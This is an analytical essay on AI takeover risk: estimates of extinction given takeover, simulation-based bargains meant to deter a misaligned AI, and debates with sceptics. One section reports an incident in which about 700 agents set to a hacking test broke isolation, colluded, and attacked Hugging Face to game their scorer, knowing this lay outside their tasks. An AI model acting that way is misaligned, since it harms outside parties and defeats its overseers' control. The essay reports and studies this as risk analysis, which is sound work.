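Matolcsi prefers a version in which the people who pay can watch the AI they are paying. He regards it as basically the same bargain, but easier to think about. The idea is older than his essay: he traces it to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later discussed it under the name "anthropic capture". In Matolcsi's version:

1. People in a successful future run a large number of simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI.
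2. In some of these, a misaligned AI takes over. It is clever enough to rule the simulated world but can't yet tell that the world is simulated.
3. The people running the simulation watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people otherwise unharmed, and alter its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
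4. If it passes, they give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
5. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it behaves as if it were.

Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to being in such a test. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is in the test and loses one planet if it isn't. Sparing them is worthwhile if

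10*p* > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* must be more than one in eleven, or about 9%. If the AI would also lose whole galaxies through delay, ten planets would be far too few, but Matolcsi says the future civilisation should then promise more than the delay would take away. It could afford to, since it would own billions of galaxies.

Soares argued that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence with a simulation. Matolcsi agrees, but says their descendants could, with the resources of many galaxies and a superintelligence of their own. They could even tamper with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it concluded people had almost no chance of solving alignment. A real AI that reached that conclusion would have to consider whether someone had planted it.

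A real AI that grew much more intelligent before deciding might become sure that its world was not a simulation, for example by doing calculations too large for anyone to bother simulating. Matolcsi's rules therefore count running such tests as a failure, and require the AI to commit itself while it is still unsure. The AI would also need to know how to make a promise that all its more intelligent successors would keep, which is much the same problem that people failed to solve when they built it.

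Even an AI that followed the rules would have to guess who was running the test. Soares sees no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to people, and thinks they might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of humans are the most likely to simulate Earth at this moment in its history. That is plausible, but misaligned AIs that had taken over their own worlds might also want to study how other AIs take over. If they ran most of the simulations, the AI could have little reason to expect a reward for sparing anyone. This is the proposal's weakest point, because it needs the AI to consider friendly simulators a substantial possibility. Matolcsi also admits that an AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from beings it had never seen.

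An AI that mainly wanted to survive might accept stricter terms. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals, give it a 50% chance if it merely left people alone, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. But he thinks such an AI could instead conquer the universe, run its own simulations of its early life, and give every copy of itself a long and safe existence. He doesn't know whether it would prefer that.

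These promises would do little to protect people who were in the AI's way during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number killed, but an AI fighting for control of the universe would readily give up a few planets to improve its chances of winning. He would still give two planets to an AI that left only some people alive and free, so an AI that had already killed most of humanity would have a reason to spare the rest.

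## How likely do researchers think extinction is, given a takeover?

Published estimates of the chance that everyone dies, given an AI takeover, run from about 10% to near certainty. They come from a handful of people, mostly in blog posts and forum comments, and few were estimating the same thing. The range excludes Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, which is for the whole chain of events, including the takeover itself.

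### The estimates side by side

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most pessimistic. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people at all, "we tend to die as a side effect". He and Yudkowsky also think an AI is very unlikely to care about people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists Yudkowsky's probability of AI doom as above 95%. If doom here means a takeover that kills everyone, he must also put the probability of extinction given takeover above 95%.

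Christiano's figure was much lower in 2023. He told Soares that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%, and that Soares's essay did a bad job of explaining why it was 50% and not 1%. In a longer set of guesses that year, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of the arrival of AI that could make human labour obsolete. Together, these again imply a 50% chance of such deaths given a takeover. By "most people" he meant more than half, so his figure for extinction would be lower.

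He has sounded more alarmed since. In September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that without better alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "then most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of such a loss of control "in the very near term". Both remarks are mainly about how likely a takeover is, and "could die" is consistent with 20% or 80% as well as with his earlier 50%.

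A commenter on Soares's 2023 essay, probably Greenblatt, gave rough probabilities for how many people would die after a misaligned takeover, and later lowered them to about 40% for more than half of humanity and 20% for more than 99%. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% and expects about half of the people now alive to die. His colleague Buck Shlegeris said in 2026 that he mostly agreed, and put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. Multiplying the 25% by the 35% gives about a 9% chance of extinction through a takeover in that period. In October 2025, another forum commenter was about 95% confident that superintelligence would lead to a takeover if it came soon, but put the chance of everyone dying as a result at only 10–30%.

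Levin starts from all possible outcomes instead of from a takeover. He gives 29% to extinction or to a few people surviving in something like a zoo, 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. He then says that, given a takeover, he would expect about 89% of people to die. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number comes out right if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average:

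(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

On that reading, 29 out of every 37 takeovers, or 78%, end in extinction or a zoo, and none kills fewer than 1% of people. If 10 of his 63 percentage points were instead takeovers that killed almost no one, the expected share of people killed would fall from 89% to 70%.

| Who, and when | Given what | What the estimate counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Yudkowsky, 2023 onwards | An AI takeover | Everyone dies | Close to certain |
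| Christiano, 2023 | An AI takeover | More than half of people die | About 50% |
| Comment on Soares's essay, 2023, later revised | A misaligned takeover | More than half die | About 40% |
| The same comment | A misaligned takeover | More than 99% die | About 20% |
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2025 | A misaligned takeover | Everyone dies within 300 years | About 25% |
| The same notes | A misaligned takeover | Expected share of people who die | About 50% |
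| Forum comment, October 2025 | An AI takeover | Everyone dies | 10–30% |
| Levin, 2026 | Nothing | Extinction, or a few survivors in a zoo | 29% |
| Levin, 2026 | An AI takeover | Expected share of people who die | About 89% |

Levin remarks that his 89% is closer to Soares and Yudkowsky in percentage points but closer to Greenblatt in the ratio of expected survivors. It is much nearer to 100% than to 50%. But he expects 11% of people to survive, which is about a fifth of Greenblatt's 50% and about a hundred times the 0.1% expected by someone who thinks 99.9% would die.

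### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

Greenblatt shows most of his working, so other people can change his numbers and see what happens. He considers three routes to extinction: industrial expansion, AIs that actively want people dead, and killing during the takeover. Industrial expansion takes the most steps:

1. He gives 85% to the AI having at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone would reward it.
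2. He gives 20% to that motive not being enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or in a race. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%, for a slight motive that exists and works.
3. He gives 30% to a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. A motive that strong would usually overcome impatience or a race, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The result is 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%.
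4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which brings the chance that people mostly survive industry to about 75%.
5. In the other 25%, industry kills a large share of humanity. He counts 15 of those 25 percentage points as extinction.

He doesn't explain how he splits the last 25%. But 15% is also the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, and he says everybody would die in that case. The remaining 10 points would then mostly cover cases where the AI has a motive but saves only some people.

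The other routes are smaller. He gives 4% to extinction caused by AIs that want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. He gives another 5% to extinction during the takeover or while the AI secures its power, assuming that industry doesn't kill everyone anyway. The total is:

15% + 4% + 5% = 24%, or about 25%

Adding the three probabilities double-counts futures in which more than one route would lead to extinction. If the routes are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, so the chance of extinction is about 22%. The difference between this and the simple sum of 24% hardly matters when the inputs are this rough.

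For total deaths, he estimates that when humanity survives a takeover, about 35% of people die on average:

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

So about half of the deaths he expects happen in futures where humanity survives. Killing during the takeover contributes much more to expected deaths than to the chance of extinction. He thinks it would kill about a quarter of people on average if industry hadn't already killed everyone.

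### Changing one input at a time

One reader of Greenblatt's notes finds his reasoning sensible but puts the chance that an AI would have even a slight motive to spare people at no more than 10–15%. The reader assigns about 1% to care that comes from training, 1% to bargains with people in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The figure for training is low because the reader thinks alignment good enough to make an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover.

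With the reader's figure, 85–90% of AIs that take over have no motive to spare anyone. If those AIs kill everyone, as Greenblatt expects, industrial expansion alone causes extinction in 85–90% of takeovers instead of 15%. The table shows the total chance of extinction from all three routes, treated as independent, after changing one of Greenblatt's inputs at a time.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Extinction, given takeover |
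|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| A slight motive is 10–15% likely instead of 85% | 86–91% |
| A slight motive fails 40% of the time, and everyone dies when it does | 53% |
| AIs that want people dead cause extinction 8% of the time instead of 4% | 26% |
| Killing during the takeover causes extinction 10% of the time instead of 5% | 27% |

Doubling either of the smaller routes adds only a few points. To reach 90% without changing his assumptions about motive, Greenblatt would have to raise his 5% for extinction during the takeover to about 88%. Changing the chance of a slight motive can by itself move his estimate most of the way to that of Soares and Yudkowsky, who agree with him about what an AI with no motive would do. How often a slight motive fails also matters a good deal, so even people who expect AIs to care somewhat have reason to argue about impatience and races between AIs.

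The 86–91% figure assumes that everyone dies whenever the AI has no motive to save them. Greenblatt's split between extinction and mass death could instead reflect how hard it is for industry to kill the last survivors. If extinction stayed at 15 out of every 25 cases in which industry killed a large share of people, the reader's figure would give a total of just under 60%, still more than twice Greenblatt's estimate.

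### Adding a deadline

A probability of extinction means little without a time limit. Greenblatt allows 300 years after the takeover, whereas Christiano's 11% covers only the ten years after powerful AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, include time directly. They give humanity an extinction hazard *m*(*t*), which is the yearly risk of dying out at time *t* if people have survived until then. The probability of surviving until time *t* is

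*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*)

and humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is the area under that curve:

*ET* = ∫₀^∞ *M*(*t*) d*t*

If the hazard never changes, the expected lifespan is 1/*m*. Growiec and Prettner use this case for dangers unrelated to AI, such as asteroids, but it is also the simplest example. At a hazard of 1% a year, the expected lifespan is 100 years, and the chance of extinction is about 10% within ten years, 63% within a century and 95% within 300 years. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore publish estimates of 10% and 95%, if one used a ten-year limit and the other used Greenblatt's 300 years.

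For an economy run by AI, they also consider a hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a steady rate *g*, its logarithm goes up by the same amount every year, and so does the hazard. A number *ε* sets how dangerous growth is. Starting from a hazard of zero, they find that

*ET* = √(π / 2*εg*)

Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year and *ε* is 0.001, a value invented for this example. The hazard is then 0.3% a year after ten years and 3% a year after a hundred. Humanity's expected lifespan is √(π / 0.0006), or about 72 years. The chance of extinction in the first ten years is 1.5%, but humanity has almost no chance of surviving 300 years. If growth were 2% a year instead, the expected lifespan would be about 280 years.

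This part of the model is about an AI that starts with good goals but that nobody can correct later. Pollution or other side effects of growth build up, and the AI doesn't change course. For an AI that doesn't care about people, Growiec and Prettner set the probability of survival to zero from the moment of takeover. Because they assume this result, the model can't help settle the dispute between Greenblatt and Soares. They also define takeover more broadly than Greenblatt does, including cases in which people voluntarily hand over their decisions.

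They conclude that AI without guaranteed alignment would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to a few decades. Nobody has measured *ε*, so this too is a judgement, but the formula shows how much the estimate depends on it. The expected lifespan would double if *ε* were four times smaller.

An average lifespan can also hide a large early risk. If a takeover had a 25% chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise let humanity live for a million years, humanity's expected lifespan would be 750,000 years. Most people would care more about the 25% chance of immediate extinction than about that average.

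### What people mean by death and doom

The definitions differ enough to change the estimates. The 2023 comment's 20% estimate for the death of more than 99% of people excludes cases where an AI freezes everyone's brains and revives them later, or lets everyone live a normal lifespan but doesn't let human civilisation continue afterwards. Under Greenblatt's 2025 definition, an AI that stopped people having children would cause extinction, because the last people would die within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

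*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked readers to pick the mildest outcome they would still call doom. Human extinction was near the severe end of the scale. In one milder outcome, an AI kept about a thousand people alive in a space station forever. In another, it sheltered a thousand people in a bunker while its industry overheated the Earth, and their descendants later repopulated the planet. A takeover in which perhaps 10% of humanity died was in the middle. Levin would group the space station with extinction, but Greenblatt would not. The polls asked about the meaning of "doom", so they don't show how likely each outcome is.

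Another poll in *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked how high the probability of doom would have to be before developing human-level AI became unacceptable. One commenter objected that this amounted to asking how many people you were willing to kill in expectation. If doom means that all 8 billion people die, accepting a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths. But if doom includes takeovers that most people survive, the same risk could mean far fewer expected deaths.

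Readers also change the meaning of estimates when they pass them on. A comment on the polls says Christiano believes most people would survive a takeover, but his 2023 guesses made that about as likely as not. Growiec and Prettner list Christiano's probability of doom as about 50% and say that such figures usually mean human extinction this century. His closest 2023 guess was 46%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave only a 20% chance that most people would die in that period, and that figure includes deaths without an AI takeover.

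Surveys could add more opinions, but they often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median of the 59 published answers was 25%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. Someone who expects every takeover to kill everyone could give the same answer to the combined question.

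### How precise the numbers are

Christiano said people should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, without learning anything new. Dividing one of his guesses by another adds to the uncertainty. If his 22% could as easily have been 15% to 30%, and his 11% could as easily have been 8% to 15%, the chance that a takeover kills most people could be anywhere from 27% to 100%. He also said that only one of his guesses, the 15% chance that AI systems built by people would take over, had much to do with his work. He advised readers not to defer to that guess, and certainly not to the others.

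The estimates aren't independent either. Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Soares and Christiano have read and answered each other for years. A commenter on Christiano's guesses had very similar ones, and suspected the similarity mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. According to Axios, a 10% probability of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company. People outside may hear it as something closer to an engineer's estimate of how often a part will fail.

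Experience can't do much to correct these guesses. Forecasters usually improve by making many predictions and seeing which come true, but nobody can do this with AI takeovers. Growiec and Prettner also repeat a warning that people on forecasting sites can safely predict survival, because their scores won't matter if everyone dies.

Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". He says people should usually act the same way whether extinction, given a takeover, is 10% or 90% likely, and Levin agrees that their disagreement matters little in practice for most people. That may be why so few people have tried to refine these estimates.

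## Is the step after takeover the weakest one left in the argument?

Whether the step after takeover is the weakest depends on how strong the other steps are. In 2026 researchers found real evidence for the earlier steps but learned hardly anything new about what an AI would do with people after a takeover.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important new evidence comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an AI-testing organisation, and Greenblatt, who was on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

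OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

Flaws in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and the agents were looking for another way to get a passing score. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. The investigators conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway.

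The attack supports some steps of the argument much better than others. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, but they pursued the score, which is a fairly mild kind of misalignment. Nobody had asked them to get into another company's computers, and they did it because it would help them pass, as instrumental convergence predicts. The evidence for long-term goals is weaker. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn things that would help the others, so they weren't pursuing only their own scores. But the whole project concerned one test and lasted a few days.

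The agents could never decide whether anyone lived, so we can infer almost nothing from their behavior about whether an AI would kill everyone after a takeover. They did cooperate well, which could help or harm people if several AIs took over together.

The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. It is also unclear how much further the agents under investigation might have gone. METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances as one of the questions.

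### How far it was from an attempted takeover

In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public talks in Toronto. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He said there was a high risk of this within three years. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go at full speed, and he stressed that his estimate doesn't come from a model.

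According to a summary by the host, Rob Wiblin, Christiano thinks the July attack went almost the way a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't see people as obstacles. Wiblin adds that the agents ended up in control of the computers running their test. METR's investigators did not examine that part, so it has had less independent checking than the attack on Hugging Face.

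The missing ambition is a gap in the early steps of the argument, because an AI that wants only a good score has little reason to seize a country. Seeing people as obstacles could lead an AI to attempt a takeover, and it is also the starting point of the interference argument for killing everyone. But lying to supervisors or keeping them busy would be an easier first move than killing them.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people won't believe that an incident like this could grow into a takeover. He writes that it might stop because the AI gets its reward and wants no further control, because the AI decides that going on is too risky, or because people notice while they can still reverse the damage. These are all reasons to doubt the steps before takeover, and they give no reason to expect that people would survive if a takeover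 happened anyway.

### Which step the hope of survival rests on

Christiano's estimates have risen quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). thezvi quotes him as saying in the November podcast that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He didn't offer a new estimate of how often a takeover would end in extinction.

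The step after takeover matters more as takeover looks more likely. The table uses Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover throughout and varies only the chance of takeover. It leaves out other causes of extinction.

| Chance of takeover | Everyone dies | No takeover | People survive a takeover | Share of the hope of survival that depends on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25% | 95% | 3.75% | 4% |
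| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 43% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 10% | 67.5% | 87% |

Whether the last step is the weakest one left depends on how much of the rest of the argument a person has already accepted. Somebody who thinks a takeover has a 5% chance expects humanity to survive almost entirely because there will be no takeover, so they can largely ignore the debate about what happens afterwards. Somebody who puts the chance at 90% must hope mostly that the AI would leave people alive after taking over.

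### The case against the last step

Psychology Today's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* splits the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book into five steps. The fourth is that superintelligent computers come to want a world without people, because people don't contribute to their goals. The writer asked ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini to evaluate the scenario, and all four picked this step as the least plausible.

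The four chatbots' agreement is weak evidence, because their developers trained them on much of the same writing. The fourth step, as worded, is also easier to dispute than what Yudkowsky and Soares think, which is that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, without wanting people gone. If the step were worded as "the AI gives people's survival no weight," the chatbots might well have picked a different one.

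A better reason to call the last step weak is that advances in AI can make takeover more likely but extinction after a takeover less likely. A more capable AI is more likely to win a conflict with people, but if it wins, it has less to fear from them and needs a smaller share of its resources to feed and guard them. Greater ability doesn't always make extinction less likely, though, because an AI that can manage without human engineers loses a strong reason to keep people alive. Soares also doubts that an AI's slight care for people would last as it became more capable.

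The last step is also the hardest to test. Developers can watch for cheating, deception and attempts to gain access, and they have seen agents break into another company's systems. But they can't give an AI control of the world to see whether people survive.

### The case against the earlier steps

Most well-known sceptics reject a much earlier step in the argument. In an open letter to Scott Alexander, Pinker makes four arguments against fear of superintelligence. He first argues that people who fear it treat intelligence as a single quantity, which rises from animals through clever humans to an AI that knows everything. Pinker says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

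Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. He points out that Pinker already doubted such progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. One example in the 2022 debate was that language models couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one, but GPT-4 could.

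Alexander also argues that different mental abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and psychologists have found a general factor of ability in people, rats and other primates. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this just below human level.

Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange on whether AI will keep getting more capable. According to Christiano, as reported by Infobae, AI systems now do around 40% of a set of freelance jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. The jobs take people about ten hours. Pinker's point about the need for experiments is more convincing, but only as a limit on how fast an AI could advance. Even a brilliant engineer has to test two new alloys to be sure which will crack first. Such testing could delay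 an AI that needed new weapons or factories to take over. The delay would help people less after a takeover, when the AI had as long as it liked.

People who fear a takeover also disagree about how soon AI will advance. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. In August 2026, Greenblatt told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI better than any human at any job around 2033. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes a more general doubt, that even the best ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much. If the slower forecasts are right, a takeover within three years is unlikely, but one in the 2030s may not be.

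Some critics also doubt that a misaligned AI would try to seize power. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss the two objections they find strongest. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than moderate power. A baker needs an oven and a lease, but owning the whole city wouldn't help her bake much more bread. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that companies have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, which more power can always serve a little better. They add that a far superior AI might find it easy to push people aside.

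The other objection is that training may produce a bundle of competing habits instead of one consistent goal. They reply that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work would have to plan, and that it would learn from planning how useful power is. Even a bundle of habits could include seeking power if training had rewarded that. They call the argument from misalignment to takeover credible but not established, and say that establishing it would probably take extensive empirical evidence. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence of that kind, but far from enough.

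### Where people disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out which kinds of premise divide optimists from pessimists about AI. They used language models to break down interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. They then paired optimists with pessimists and found that one person could not hold both conclusions in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on AI's effects on human relationships.

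The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. On existential risk, they mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation the way spam filters block junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a single bug for a century or more.

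LeCun and Yampolskiy therefore disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people can recover from failures. The answers determine whether there is a takeover. In Koçak and colleagues' summary, neither man's case depends on what an AI would do with people after taking over.

How much people disagree about a step is an imperfect guide to how weak it is, though. Podcast guests may skip the last step because it seems obvious to them, and Koçak and colleagues found that about three-quarters of all the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Even so, the comparison fits the other evidence. People who doubt that AI is dangerous mostly doubt that it could take over. Among people who think a takeover is likely, such as Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt, estimates differ most on the last step.

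A sceptic about takeover can also lower the final number much further than a sceptic about extermination can. Shlegeris's and Greenblatt's figures together imply a 9% chance of extinction through takeover. Cutting Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover to 10%, the lowest published figure, reduces the total to 3.5%. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25% but thought a takeover had only a 1% chance would get 0.25%.

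### Losing power without dying

Even if the last step in the argument fails, the outcome could still be a catastrophe. The philosopher Adam Bales has examined what it means for AI systems to gain power and for people to lose it, and when the first leads to the second. An AI can gain power without people losing any. For example, if it finds a cheaper way to take salt out of seawater, it can do something new without reducing what anyone else can do. But if it gains control of the only water supply in a desert city, the residents lose power to it.

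Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, drawing on Bales, name three ways a takeover could be a catastrophe: people could lose control over humanity's future, lose so much control that they could no longer lead flourishing lives, or die out. Only the last requires anyone to die. Rendall and colleagues also treat loss of control as a danger in itself, and one that could later threaten survival.

Bales's work also bears on the earlier steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite him to support their claim that extreme power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate power. But he has also examined reasons why an advanced AI might not obey the axioms of rational choice. An agent that obeys these axioms acts as if it were maximising a single score. If an advanced AI didn't obey them, predictions based on a perfectly consistent maximiser, including some predictions that it would kill everyone,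 would be less reliable.

Comfortable disempowerment would not obviously be a catastrophe. Hardly anybody alive today has a noticeable influence on humanity's future, and a person with a warm house, good health and plenty of friends might not notice losing what little they had to an AI. But people today can join together to remove a government, and even the worst dictators die. If an AI did not age and could not be overthrown, people would have no remedy if it later treated them worse. They would also lose whatever else they might have chosen to do over the next million years. How bad that is depends on how much someone values self-government and the distant future, and reasonable people differ about both.

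### How much depends on the answer

In the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said he hadn't thought much about whether everyone would die. He found a chance of billions dying unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and he wanted humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, not just survive. Greenblatt said there that a takeover would obviously be terrible whether or not the AI killed everybody, and that he hoped this question wasn't what kept people from worrying about alignment. Christiano still held much the same view in his 2026 lectures. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but said it would end human self-determination even if they didn't.

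Whether the last step matters to someone depends on what they want to protect. Suppose a parent rates extinction as a loss of 1, and living on without power as a loss of 0.2. Someone devoted to the long-term future might rate living on without power at 0.99, because humanity has lost nearly everything it could have become. If *d* is the chance of extinction after a takeover and *L* is the loss from living on without power, the expected loss from a takeover is

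*d* + (1 − *d*) × *L*

When *d* increases from 25% to 95%, the parent's expected loss rises from 0.40 to 0.96, while the other person's expected loss barely changes, from 0.993 to 0.9995. So Christiano and Greenblatt can reasonably say that the answer makes little difference to them, even though it matters a lot to the parent.

It could also matter to governments. Suppose that shutting down the world's data centres and much of its power supply would cut the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points, but kill 500 million people. If every takeover killed all 8 billion people, the shutdown would save 800 million lives on average and be worth it. If takeovers killed half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt expects, it would save only 400 million. Someone counting only deaths would then reject the shutdown, while someone who also counted the loss of self-government might still support it.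 The risk is unacceptable either way, which is a good reason to act but doesn't settle how much to give up.

### Telling people they will die

One participant in the 2023 discussion objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls the distant universe. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that death was nearly certain, and many people took Soares to be saying the same. If that was false, the objector wrote, saying it would be "deceptive rhetoric", because it would frighten people into supporting a cause they might otherwise care less about. The objector compared it to climate campaigners falsely claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

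Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that every future he found plausible for humanity involved something he would call death. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on, confined to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people care mainly about themselves and their families, and guessed that they would change their minds if they thought about it.

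This answers the charge of insincerity better than the charge of carelessness. The objector worried that a convenient claim might get less scrutiny than an inconvenient one. Soares replied that he hadn't thought about the question in great depth, because he was mostly concerned with making the future of the universe wonderful. His reply is honest about his priorities, but it means he has checked the claim about death less than the people who hear it would probably want. Another participant had assumed that nearly everyone in the field put the probability of extinction above 90%, and was surprised to find that certain extinction wasn't the general view.

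The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position paper is worded more carefully than the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Unlike the title, that prediction could be true even if most people survived.

Christiano's lectures contain a claim that does depend on the last step. He told his audience that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, more than anything else. If an AI accident has probability *q* and ordinary causes share out the rest as they do now, the accident is the likeliest cause of death when

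*q* > (1 − *q*) / 4

which means that *q* is above 20%. If each person had a 50% chance of dying in a takeover, a takeover would need to be more than 40% likely within their lifetimes. If takeovers killed only one person in ten, even a certain takeover wouldn't make the claim true.

The claim became stronger still in print. The headline of Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report on the lecture, says readers will most likely die in an accident caused by AI. Christiano's statement would be true if the risk were 21%, but the headline requires a risk above 50%.
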